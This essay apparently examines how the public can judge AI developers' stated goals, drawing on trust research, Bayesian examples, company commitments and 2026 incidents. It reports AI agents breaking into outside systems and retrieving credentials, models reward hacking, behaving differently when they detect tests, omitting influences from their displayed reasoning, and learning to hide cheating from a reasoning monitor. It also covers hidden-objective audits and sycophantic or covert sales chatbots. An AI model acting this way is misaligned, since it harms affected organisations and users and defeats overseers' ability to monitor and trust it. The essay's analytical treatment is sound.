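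People go wrong when they overestimate how hard a signal is to fake. A customer who believes that only 40% of untrustworthy chatbots are warm will put the probability that a chatbot is trustworthy at 0.69 after a pleasant conversation, when it should be 0.51. She can make a similar mistake by counting several cues separately. Warmth, a human name, humour, praise and emojis would together raise the probability to 0.57 if they were independent and equally weak signals. But one instruction in a system prompt can produce all five, so the last four may add almost no evidence.

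The 85% is invented, but a high figure is plausible because it is easy to make a model warm. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, made five models warmer by training them on 1,617 conversations with replies rewritten to be more empathetic. They also made two of the models warmer with only a system prompt. Any company could do the same, and all have a commercial reason to. In the first experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 76% of participants said they would prefer an even more humanlike AI.

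Likewise, a likeable chief executive doesn't prove that a company has good intentions. American voters' low ratings of AI executives also suggest that few companies could rely on a chief executive's appeal.

Bayes' rule also shows that a flattering chatbot's approval is weak evidence that someone was right. The models tested by Cheng and colleagues took the writer's side in 51% of cases where the forum had judged the writer to be wrong. If someone thinks she is equally likely to have been right or wrong in a quarrel, approval from these models should raise her confidence that she was right only from 50% to 66%, even if they always side with people who were right. This treats the forum's verdicts as correct, which they won't always be. If the models sometimes criticise people who were right, their approval is even weaker evidence.

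A warm persona could even be a slight reason to trust a system less. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested their warmer models and the originals on medical questions, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, and the warmer models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The gap grew to 11 points when the user also stated a false belief. The warmer models did about as well as the originals on most standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a company that checked only those tests could miss the problem.

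Warmth seems to cause the mistakes, since two models trained to be cold on the same conversations did about as well as the originals or better. But the researchers compared each model with a warmer version of itself, not warm and cold products from different companies, so a customer can't conclude from their results that the friendlier of two chatbots on the market makes more mistakes.

### When character is evidence

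Consistent behaviour is harder to fake than a friendly tone. It also lets people predict what a system will do, so they may notice when it acts out of character. When Grok began bringing up South Africa in answers to unrelated questions in May 2025, users could tell at once that something was wrong. A chatbot with no settled character could change its behaviour without anyone noticing.

Predictable behaviour is not enough, however. Mayer and colleagues describe a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news, and a chatbot can flatter people just as consistently. A chatbot's character is evidence of trustworthiness when it leads the chatbot to do things that a badly motivated company would not want. Suppose a customer asks the bookshop's chatbot about an expensive new novel, and it tells her that she probably won't enjoy it. Suppose also that honest chatbots discourage a purchase in 30%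 of such conversations, while chatbots instructed to promote the book do so in 3%. If she initially thought the chatbot was equally likely to be either kind, she should now think it about 91% likely to be honest.

A customer can treat a bookshop chatbot's criticism of a book as a sign of honesty only if she knows which books the shop is paid to promote. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the persuasive chatbots criticised unsponsored books much more often than sponsored ones. Criticism that costs the shop money is evidence of honesty, but criticism that helps it sell sponsored books is part of the sales pitch. People therefore need to know a system's commercial goals before they can learn much from its character.

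The character must also be specific enough that someone can show when the system departs from it. If a developer promises a "warm and helpful" assistant, almost any conversation fits. A promise that the assistant never recommends a product because someone paid for it rules out much more, but one customer still can't check it from her own conversation. Someone has to compare many conversations, and the company has to face consequences if they show that it broke its promise. Under these conditions, a consistent character makes accountability easier to enforce, but it can't replace the people who check it.

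Warmth is also not inherently deceptive. A developer may choose a gentle tone because people who are ill or grieving find blunt answers hard to take in. Warmth may not have to make a model less accurate either. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained their models on kinder replies without also training them to stay accurate when a user was upset, but a developer could try to do both.

But users can't tell from a chatbot's tone whether its developer managed this. The warmer models had the most difficulty with sad users, with an error rate 6.8 points higher than the originals' on plain questions and 11.9 points higher when the user expressed sadness. A well-meaning developer could produce this result without knowing it. Outsiders can test for it by asking a chatbot the same questions with and without a sentence such as "I've been feeling down lately" and comparing the answers. If a developer published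 the results and others could reproduce them, people would have a better reason to trust the model than its kind words.

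## How much does a developer's record count against its stated aims?

A developer's actions are usually better evidence of its aims than its statements, especially if it has kept a promise when doing so seriously hurt its own interests. The public reacts to such conduct. Downloads of Anthropic's chatbot Claude roughly doubled in two days in February 2026, when the company refused to work with the US Department of Defense because of concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons. But downloads don't measure trust, and a developer that reports its own failures can look worse than one that hides them.

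### Why conduct is better evidence than a promise

Suppose the bookshop promises never to take money for recommendations. Publishing the promise is easy, so honest and dishonest shops will both do it. In an ordinary week no publisher offers much money, and even a dishonest shop mostly keeps its word. But if a large publisher offers half a year's profit, a shop that refuses has done something most dishonest shops would not do.

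The table applies Bayes' rule to invented numbers. The customer starts out thinking that the shop is equally likely to be honest or dishonest.

| Cost of keeping the promise | Honest shops that keep it | Dishonest shops that keep it | Probability of honesty if the shop keeps it | Probability of honesty if the shop breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| High | 80% | 10% | 89% | 18% |

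When the shop gives up little by keeping its promise, one breach changes the customer's opinion far more than one kept promise does. To bring her back to 50%, the shop would have to keep its word about five more times or refuse the large offer once. It can therefore be reasonable to give bad conduct more weight than good conduct, as long as the good conduct required little sacrifice.

A record is still only evidence about the past. OpenAI's chief executive called advertising a last resort before the company adopted it. A developer that resists commercial pressure while it has ample funding may give in when money runs short. A good record also reveals little about what goals a new model will pursue.

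### How people weigh failures

In 1993, the psychologist Paul Slovic found in research on nuclear energy that negative events affected people's reported trust much more than positive ones. He called the idea that trust is easier to destroy than to create the asymmetry principle. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) found the same pattern in a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. But British opinion already leaned against such food, so bad news may have had more effect partly because it fitted what people believed. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), which reports two surveys about nuclear power and the food supply, found evidence that people's initial trust mattered, as did whether the news was good or bad.

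Both explanations could apply to AI companies. Most Americans in the CBS poll thought the companies wanted more power, so a report of misconduct would confirm what they already suspected. Someone who likes a company may read the same report as an isolated mistake.

People also treat dishonesty differently from incompetence. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, explain the difference by what people think a single act can prove. A skilled accountant can have a bad day, so one mistake is weak evidence that she is incompetent. But people assume an honest accountant never cheats, while a dishonest one behaves well whenever it suits her. One fraud therefore seems to prove dishonesty, and years of honest work afterwards do little to disprove it.

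To test how an accused person should respond, the researchers showed 200 students a video of a job interview. The applicant's former employer had accused her of filing a tax return that understated a client's income. Some students heard that she hadn't known the rules, and others that she had done it on purpose. She then either apologised and promised not to do it again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

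An apology generally worked better when the job candidate was accused of incompetence, and a denial worked better when she was accused of dishonesty. Her response affected how honest she seemed, whether the students would hire her and how much responsibility they would give her. The pattern did not appear in their general willingness to put themselves at risk with her, which is the measure closest to trust as Mayer and colleagues define it. A second study added evidence of whether she was guilty. When the evidence showed that she was, she did better if she had apologised than if she had denied the accusation.

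These experiments compare apologies with denials, so they don't directly show that people forgive incompetence more readily than moral failures. Rhodes, Clarke and Yamaguchi support that claim with other studies, which found that an organisation loses more trust through moral failures than through failures of performance, and that apologies repair less of the damage from moral failures.

The difference may be smaller for AI products. In the phone-plan experiments by McGrath and colleagues, hidden sponsorship and bad recommendations damaged trust by about the same amount. But people may not think a recommendation tool has a character that one dishonest act could reveal. They are more likely to think that of the company behind it.

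### Have companies kept their voluntary commitments?

By the end of 2024, AI companies had published evidence of keeping only about half of what they promised the White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that signed eight voluntary commitments, most of them in 2023. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company has outsiders test its models for dangerous abilities.

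The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

A company could score zero without having broken its promise. Wang and colleagues counted only what the companies had published, so a company that guarded its weights well but didn't publish how scored zero. Some of the signatories hardly develop models at all, so a promise to protect weights fits them poorly. The scores could also be too high, because the researchers relied on the companies' own documents and did not use journalists' reports or outside analysis. Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after making a commitment, companies publish what they have done to meet it.

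A promise to publish something is easier to check, because outsiders can see whether the document exists. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. Eight of them had not done so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

American voters' opinions don't match these results. In the co/efficient survey of May 2026, voters viewed Apple positively and OpenAI negatively, the reverse of their scores. Of the six companies that Wang and colleagues scored highest, voters viewed only three positively. Few voters are likely to have seen the scores, and their familiarity with a company's products may influence them more.

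### Anthropic in February 2026

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and removed a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In the same month, it lost military work because it would not give up its position on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's pledge to pause was valuable as evidence because keeping it would have required a large sacrifice. Anthropic withdrew the pledge openly, which is better than leaving it in place and ignoring it, because people could see that they should no longer rely on it. But if a company can withdraw a promise before it has to make the sacrifice, people have less reason to rely on its other promises.

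The dispute with the Department of Defense gave people evidence of the opposite kind. *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI replaced Anthropic on a contract worth up to $200 million. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian-leaning research organisation, praised Anthropic in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) for holding to its ethics despite "potentially crippling policy responses" from the government. A company that only pretended to care about surveillance would have been much less likely to accept that risk. Anthropic's refusal is weaker evidence about its other promises, including those on safety.

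OpenAI announced its deal on Friday 27 February. On Saturday, US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% from the day before, according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), written for the market research firm Sensor Tower. The usual daily change is 9%, according to Tech Digest. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store also grew by 775% on Saturday. Claude's downloads rose by 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday, and Claude became the most popular iPhone app in the United States.

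These figures make the loss to ChatGPT look larger than it probably was. Even after quadrupling, uninstalls may be a tiny share of users, and the reports don't give the number of uninstalls. ChatGPT's downloads rose by 14% just before the announcement, then fell by 13% on Saturday and a further 5% on Sunday. If each change is relative to the day before, Sunday's downloads were only about 6% below their level before the rise. ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash* puts ChatGPT's daily mobile users at 250.5 million worldwide despite the backlash.

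The jump in uninstalls was so sudden that the news almost certainly caused most of it. But it's much less clear why people reacted. Some may have admired Anthropic for keeping its word, while others opposed any military use of AI, disliked the government or were curious about an app in the news. The data also don't track individuals, so we can't tell how many people switched. Someone who installed Claude may have kept ChatGPT, and someone who deleted ChatGPT may have reinstalled it a week later.

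Leaving was also unusually easy, because people could download a comparable chatbot for free. This fits Levine's prediction that people will act on their distrust once they have a useful alternative. The episode did not make Anthropic popular with the wider public, at least not for long, since voters in the co/efficient survey viewed both companies negatively less than three months later. The survey can't show whether the dispute changed their opinion, because pollsters did not question the same voters before and after it.

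### How OpenAI disclosed three incidents

During 2026, OpenAI's AI agents gained access to or took over other organisations' systems in several incidents. The company has said its models took actions it did not intend, so the incidents mostly show how well it controls its models. The way it told people about them is better evidence of its integrity.

In July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, reported an attack by AI agents but did not yet know which model they ran on. OpenAI admitted responsibility only afterwards, according to Scientific American. The admission gave the public important information, but Hugging Face was already investigating, so OpenAI may have expected the truth to come out. Outside investigators later published their own reports, so people did not have to rely only on OpenAI's account.

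In early September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki. OpenAI officials had known for weeks without disclosing it, according to CTech, which cites Reuters. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and said that more transparency was needed about such events.

**Australian government websites.** When OpenAI made that statement, it had known for more than three weeks that one of its agents had broken into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It found the breach while reviewing past training and tests after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs much of what happened next from emails and text messages that the Australian government released.

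| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
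| Late September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public | More than 95 |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology | 101 |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologises at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |

OpenAI sent its email to an address that the agency uses for security tips from the public. Albanese called this way of notifying the government "unacceptable" and said the company had taken "way too long", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovering the breach and notifying the government "validating and investigating the facts". The government caused some of the later delay, because the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email arrived.

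The first notice also turned out to be incomplete. In the email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. Eighteen days later, OpenAI said publicly that the model had retrieved credentials, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI may have learned more in the meantime, but someone who compares the two statements could also suspect that it had played down the breach, and the statements alone don't show which explanation is right.

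OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a hearing in Sydney that the response was "not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. He said staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter, so they had wanted to contact technical staff on the other side.

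Kwon's explanation presents the delay as poor judgement. The experiments by Kim and colleagues suggest that an apology was the right response if the public accepts this explanation. People who think OpenAI delayed to protect itself will see a failure of integrity, and an apology is less effective at repairing trust after that kind of failure.

OpenAI has since reported another incident much faster, alerting the New South Wales state government within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. A study cited by Rhodes and colleagues found that changes in procedure can make an apology seem more sincere. But OpenAI gave this notice about a week before the hearing, when another delay would have been very damaging. Prompt reporting will be better evidence of the company's intentions when it is under less scrutiny.

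The breach's effect on Australians' trust is unknown. In August, before the breach became public, a JWS Research survey found that 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity. Repeating the question would show whether opinion had changed, but not whether the breach was the cause. The headline of Roy Morgan's *Bunnings is Australia’s most trusted brand* already reported growing distrust of OpenAI, so a fair estimate would have to compare any fall in trust with the fall expected from that trend alone.

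### Do candid developers look worse than silent ones?

Suppose two developers each have ten incidents in a year. One searches its records, finds eight and reports them all. The other doesn't search, and journalists uncover two. Someone who counts known incidents will think the first developer is four times as dangerous, although it is equally dangerous and much more honest.

The Australian inquiry shows how hard it is to compare developers by their known incidents. OpenAI's review covered billions of training and test runs. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had examined hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government websites. Anthropic's models may have behaved better, or its search may have missed something. The public can't tell which from the companies' statements, so OpenAI's longer list of known incidents doesn't establish that its models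 are less safe.

OpenAI also agreed at the hearing that the breach might not have been found without its email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). It might therefore have faced no consequences if it had stayed silent. Instead, it had to apologise to parliament, and a government taskforce is considering whether it committed a crime. Other developers could conclude that disclosing a breach is too damaging. But much of Albanese's criticism was about how late and how casually OpenAI reported the breach, so they could also conclude that they should report sooner.

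In the experiments by Schilke and Reimann and by Long and colleagues, those who admitted to using AI lost less trust than those who were exposed. But breaking into a government portal is much more serious than using AI for ordinary work, and a developer that admitted to it would probably lose more trust.

A developer suspected of bad intentions may be tempted to deny them. Fuoli et al. note that specialists in crisis communication generally recommend an apology, but that denial worked better in experiments on trust between individuals when someone was accused of deliberately abusing trust for personal gain. If Kim and colleagues' second result carries over to companies, denial loses this advantage when proof of guilt emerges, but a developer that controls all the records may think such proof is unlikely to emerge.

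A legal duty to report incidents would make silence riskier for developers. The United States had no such duty when the wiki incident became public (Fortune, 2026). The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two. Kwon told the Australian hearing that OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure because it would set "clear expectations".

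If every developer had to search for incidents and report them in the same way, their records would be easier to compare, and an honest developer would no longer stand out merely for reporting more. But reports to a regulator don't help the public judge a developer if the regulator keeps the details to itself. The European Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report on the German wiki but would not say when, so the public could not tell whether the company had met the deadline.

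## How can a stated goal be checked, and does checking raise trust?

Outsiders can test some of what a developer says about its AI system's goals, but most people have to rely on someone else to do it. They say independent checks would make them trust AI more, but there is little evidence that they can tell a thorough check from an empty one.

### Why publishing more may not help

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), taken from her Reith Lectures for the BBC, the philosopher Onora O'Neill observed that British institutions were publishing more than ever while people reported trusting them less. She argued that transparency removes secrecy, but deception is what damages trust, and an organisation can publish a great deal and still deceive people. Publication may even encourage deception, because people who know that everything they write will become public "may massage the truth".

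In *Transparency is Surveillance*, Nguyen argues that experts who must justify every decision to non-experts may offer reasons that sound acceptable instead of their real ones, or avoid decisions they can't easily explain.

O'Neill thinks people place trust well when they can trace a specific claim to a particular source and check it. A customer can't check a bookshop's online claim that "We put readers first", but a journalist could check "No publisher has paid for a place in our recommendations since January" by asking publishers, and a court could do so by examining the accounts. *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017), a later briefing, adds that people with little time or knowledge often can't assess published material. O'Neill also warns against simply aiming for more trust. Bernie Madoff's clients trusted him for almost two decades while he defrauded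 them, and more trust would only have made the fraud easier.

O'Neill's evidence that transparency failed is weak, because trust may have fallen for many other reasons while transparency grew. She also doubts that people trust less, since those who tell pollsters they distrust hospital consultants still want their operations. If trust hasn't fallen, there is no failure to explain. But her account of what makes a claim worth trusting doesn't depend on whether trust has fallen.

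### Trust in whoever does the checking

Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, argue that ordinary people can't judge individual AI systems because they lack the expertise, encounter too many systems, and often don't know that one is involved. But they can form a view of whether competent people examine these systems and have the power to act on what they find.

Drawing on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, Knowles and Richards name three things that such an institution needs:

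- **Signs with a shared meaning.** A white coat in a hospital tells patients who the doctor is. AI has no equivalent sign that a system is trustworthy.
- **Rules that somebody visibly enforces.** If companies break the rules and nothing happens, people stop believing in the rules.
- **Power, with limits on it.** Regulators must be able to stop a harmful system, and people should not have to rely on the regulators' good will either.

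In Knowles and Richards's view, a regulator that announces it has withdrawn a harmful chatbot builds more public trust than a company that explains how its chatbot works. They even expect public explanations to erode trust, because such explanations imply that people must decide for themselves which systems are safe. They want companies to write their technical documentation for expert auditors, who could build a body of decisions about particular systems, much as courts do.

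Knowles and Richards's paper is theoretical, and some evidence counts against its argument. In the Singapore study by Prissé and colleagues, a company gained far more trust by fully explaining its technology than by following international standards. But following a standard differs from passing an audit backed by sanctions, so Knowles and Richards could still be right about audits.

They also assumed that the public doesn't choose AI and so can't punish bad companies by leaving. That was more accurate in 2021 than it is now. About half of US adults use chatbots, and some deleted ChatGPT over OpenAI's military contract. But those users were reacting to public news, and they could not have left over a system prompt instruction they never saw.

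O'Neill's lectures describe how audits can reward the wrong behaviour. British schools judged by exam results had a reason to choose the exam board with the easiest papers, and hospitals judged by waiting lists had a reason to favour whatever treatments shortened the lists fastest. Similarly, if an auditor counted how often the bookshop's chatbot praised sponsored novels, the shop could pass by making the chatbot describe all the other novels flatly, a tactic strongly associated with sales in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues. O'Neill proposes that companies account for their work to independent people with enough time and experience to judge it, instead of reducing it to a few numbers.

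### What outsiders can test

#### Published system prompts

A published system prompt is useful only if the live chatbot runs on it. Outsiders with access to the same model can test this by giving their own copy the published prompt, sending the same requests to that copy and the live chatbot, and comparing the answers.

Suppose testers ask each version for a holiday novel 100 times. Their copy recommends a certain thriller 20 times, and the bookshop's chatbot recommends it 61 times. That difference is far too large to be due to chance. If the shop steered customers more gently, and its chatbot recommended the thriller 25% of the time, the testers would need about 1,100 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A consumer organisation could run that many conversations, but a customer couldn't.

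A difference doesn't prove dishonesty, since the shop may have updated its model or catalogue. Even when there is a match, the chatbot may have other aims. Grok, for example, searched for Elon Musk's opinions although nothing in its published prompt told it to.

#### Behaviour specifications

Outsiders can also test a model against its behaviour specification by writing situations the specification covers and seeing whether the model behaves as promised. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, lets businesses adjust and restrict what Claude does but not turn it against users' basic interests. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda.

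The bookshop experiment can serve as a rough test of such promises, although Salvi and colleagues didn't design it as one. Models from both companies took part, and neither company's models were reliably worse than the others at selling sponsored books.

The models may predate their developers' current documents, but even if they don't, it isn't clear whether they broke the developers' promises. Both developers allow businesses to use their models commercially, and a chatbot that recommends a novel the business wants to sell is doing what any shop assistant does. Giving caveats about the other novels only because nobody paid for them is harder to defend. Reasonable auditors could disagree about whether this works against the customer's basic interests. A specification that listed examples of permitted and forbidden sales talk would be easier to test.

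Some outsiders now routinely test how models behave. UA.News' *Моделі OpenAI й Anthropic рідше обходять систему оцінювання*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes a public tracker run by the start-up Gray Swan. It covers 17 measures, including ideological bias and "dark patterns" (designs that manipulate users). Another is reward hacking, where a model exploits a gap in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases, compared with 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

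These figures concern what the trained models pursue, regardless of what their developers' documents promise. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself and controls the conclusions. But it has also developed 12 other safety tests with Nvidia, whose models it ranks, so readers have some reason to ask how independent it is.

Good results in a test may not carry over to ordinary use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) found that leading models could distinguish tests from real conversations much better than chance. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass and still mislead customers.

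#### The model's own account of its reasoning

A user might look for signs of a hidden aim in the reasoning a chatbot displays. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested how complete such reasoning is. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a hint about the answer, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

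Both models are now old, so these rates may not apply to current ones. But the result shows that a model can leave out something that determined its answer. If a chatbot's displayed reasoning never mentions a sponsor, that is only weak evidence that no sponsor influenced the answer.

Training models to produce more acceptable reasoning can make their misbehaviour harder to detect. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), researchers at OpenAI used one model to read another's reasoning and catch it cheating on programming tasks. When they penalised the monitored model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to keep cheating without revealing that intention. O'Neill described something similar in people who know that others will read what they write.

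In September 2026, OpenAI said that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, meaning that its reasoning had become less useful for detecting misconduct. Detecting misconduct is even harder for outsiders, because companies often show users only a summary of the reasoning.

#### Audits for hidden objectives

An auditor can also examine the model itself. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where chocolate didn't belong, because it had learned that this would score higher. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model.

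Three of the four teams found the planted objective. The fourth, which could converse with the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data, did not. An experiment with four teams and one planted objective can't give a reliable success rate, but it suggests that access matters, and most outsiders have no more access than the fourth team had.

### How much companies publish

Outsiders can test a company's claims about its models only if the company makes some. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers from 0 to 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), published in October, gives the 2023 average as 37 and still treats the 2025 index, the third edition, as the latest.

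The fall does not mean that companies became less open by that amount. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* explains that the researchers first updated their original criteria in 2025, adding questions about data acquisition, use of the models and monitoring. They also scored some companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The new questions could explain part of Meta's drop from 60 to 31, though the added companies can't have affected its score.

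According to Stanford (2025), the 13 companies fell into three groups, with scores of around 75, 35 and 15. IBM scored highest, at 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, at 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle. Releasing a model for anyone to download didn't guarantee a high score, since DeepSeek and Meta both do this and scored poorly.

Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing resources, and how people use their models and are affected by them. The lack of information about use and effects matters most for judging goals. A developer could check its own records to see whether its chatbot changes what people buy or believe, but outsiders have to run expensive experiments to find out.

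The index measures disclosure, so a company with bad aims could score well by describing its model fully. The scores also don't seem to influence public opinion much. American voters like some of the five well-known companies in the middle group and dislike others.

### Who checks, and what happens to a company that fails?

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that month that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could get the kind of access that the fourth auditing team lacked. But these are the companies' own promises, and an evaluator who works at a company's invitation may hesitate to criticise it.

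Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), and nobody can enforce it in court. Companies have a patchy record on their earlier White House commitments, so the public has reason to wait for results.

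State laws go further. Illinois will require annual outside audits from 2028, and California's registry of AI auditors should help people find out who is doing the auditing. A registry can't ensure that an auditor is thorough, but a public list makes it easier to notice if one firm passes everyone it audits.

California also has a law against some false claims, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. It forbids developers of the most powerful models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from those models. A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives the public some reason to believe a developer's safety claims, because lying could cost the developer money.

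But the bookshop's sponsorship is not a catastrophic risk. If the shop falsely denies that publishers pay it, the relevant law is ordinary consumer protection, which forbids deceptive business practices whether or not AI is involved. However, the shop faces a penalty only if somebody finds the payments or the instructions.

An audit law also doesn't ensure that the public learns anything. O'Neill complained that audits supposedly made British institutions accountable to the public but in practice made them accountable to regulators, government departments and funders. An AI auditor could similarly report only to a regulator. Knowles and Richards think regulators can earn trust without asking people to read technical reports, but people would at least have to see that the regulator acts on those reports.

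### Do people trust a checked system more?

*Trust in Artificial Intelligence: A Global Study* (2023), by researchers at the University of Queensland and KPMG, surveyed more than 17,000 people in 17 countries. Three-quarters said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it came with assurances such as monitoring for accuracy, independent ethical review or certification. That answer was largely predictable, since few people would say that a safeguard makes them less willing. The result also doesn't show how much more they would trust the system, or whether they would use it differently.

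*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) provides more direct evidence. In a survey of 302 people, a certification label raised both trust in an AI and willingness to use it, with a larger effect in high-stakes situations than in low-stakes ones. In 12 interviews, the researchers found that labels could ease worries about privacy and data protection but did less for doubts about the AI's performance.

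Participants rated described situations, so we don't know whether a label would change what people do when they are busy and want an answer. The study also doesn't show whether the extra trust was deserved, because a survey about labels can't establish whether certified systems are safer or more honest.

People who trust a system because of a label may not stop paying attention. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (Ding, Wu and Wang, 2026), a survey of 10,294 Chinese adults, suggests that trust and caution can go together. It measured four kinds of trust in AI. People who were generally inclined to trust automated technology saw more benefits in AI and also more risks. Only those who believed the technology was well-meaning saw fewer risks.

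A stated goal or an "ethical AI" seal encourages belief in good intentions, so the second result is a reason for concern. But the survey was taken at one point in time, so it doesn't show what caused what. Ding and colleagues also asked about perceived risk, not about whether people check an AI's answers. They raise the possibility that people who believe the government controls AI know about its risks and still rely on it more, as a driver might go faster in a car with better brakes.

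### When can trust and good conduct last together?

If everyone trusts a developer and nobody checks, the developer has less reason to deserve that trust. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, March 2026) studies this problem with evolutionary game theory, in which strategies spread because people copy those that earn others a higher payoff. The paper defines trust as checking less often, which is close to Mayer and colleagues' definition.

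The players are users and developers. A developer either makes a safe system, which costs extra, or an unsafe one, which brings a penalty when people use it. In the bookshop, "safe" could mean that the chatbot keeps to its stated goal and "unsafe" that it secretly promotes sponsored books. Each user and developer meet for several rounds, and the user follows one of five strategies:

- **Always use.** The user never checks.
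- **Never use.** The user stays away whatever the developer does.
- **Always check.** The user tries the system, checks it every round and stops using it if it is unsafe.
- **Check, then trust.** The user checks every round at first. After a run of safe rounds, she keeps using the system but checks only occasionally.
- **Check, then distrust.** The user checks every round at first. After a run of unsafe rounds, she stays away and checks only occasionally whether the system has improved.

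The user's payoff is *b*ᵤ from a safe system and μ*b*ᵤ from an unsafe one, where μ is negative if the unsafe system harms her. Each check lowers her payoff by ε. The developer gains *b*꜀ when someone uses its system, loses *c* by making the system safe, and loses *v* in penalties if the system is unsafe.

In most of their examples, Bashir and colleagues set both benefits at 4, the cost of safety at 0.5 and μ at −0.2. The game lasts ten rounds, a run is three rounds, and "occasionally" means a quarter of the time. The next table shows average payoffs per round with these numbers, a cost of 0.1 per check and a penalty of 0.1.

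| User's strategy | User, safe system | User, unsafe system | Developer, safe system | Developer, unsafe system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use | 4.00 | −0.80 | 3.50 | 3.90 |
| Never use | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| Always check | 3.90 | −0.18 | 3.50 | 0.39 |
| Check, then trust | 3.95 | −0.18 | 3.50 | 0.39 |
| Check, then distrust | 3.90 | −0.13 | 3.50 | 0.39 |

An unsafe developer earns more than a safe one if users never check (3.90 against 3.50), but if users do check, the unsafe developer loses them after the first round and averages only 0.39. If all users at least try the system, a safe developer earns more than an unsafe one as long as more than about 11% of them check, so a small group of vigilant users can protect the rest.

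But once developers are safe, users have a reason to stop checking, because a user who never checks gets a payoff of 4.00, slightly more than one who does. If too few users check, developers again gain by building unsafe systems. In one simulation where each check lowered a user's payoff by 0.5, users repeatedly checked less, were exploited by developers, and became careful again. When each check lowered the payoff by 1, most users stopped checking, developers turned unsafe, and users eventually gave up on the technology.

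Bashir and colleagues find three outcomes that can last:

1. **Developers are unsafe and nobody uses their systems.** This can last when unsafe systems harm users (μ < 0).
2. **Developers are unsafe and everybody uses their systems.** This can last when the systems still do users some good (μ > 0) and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety (*v* < *c*).
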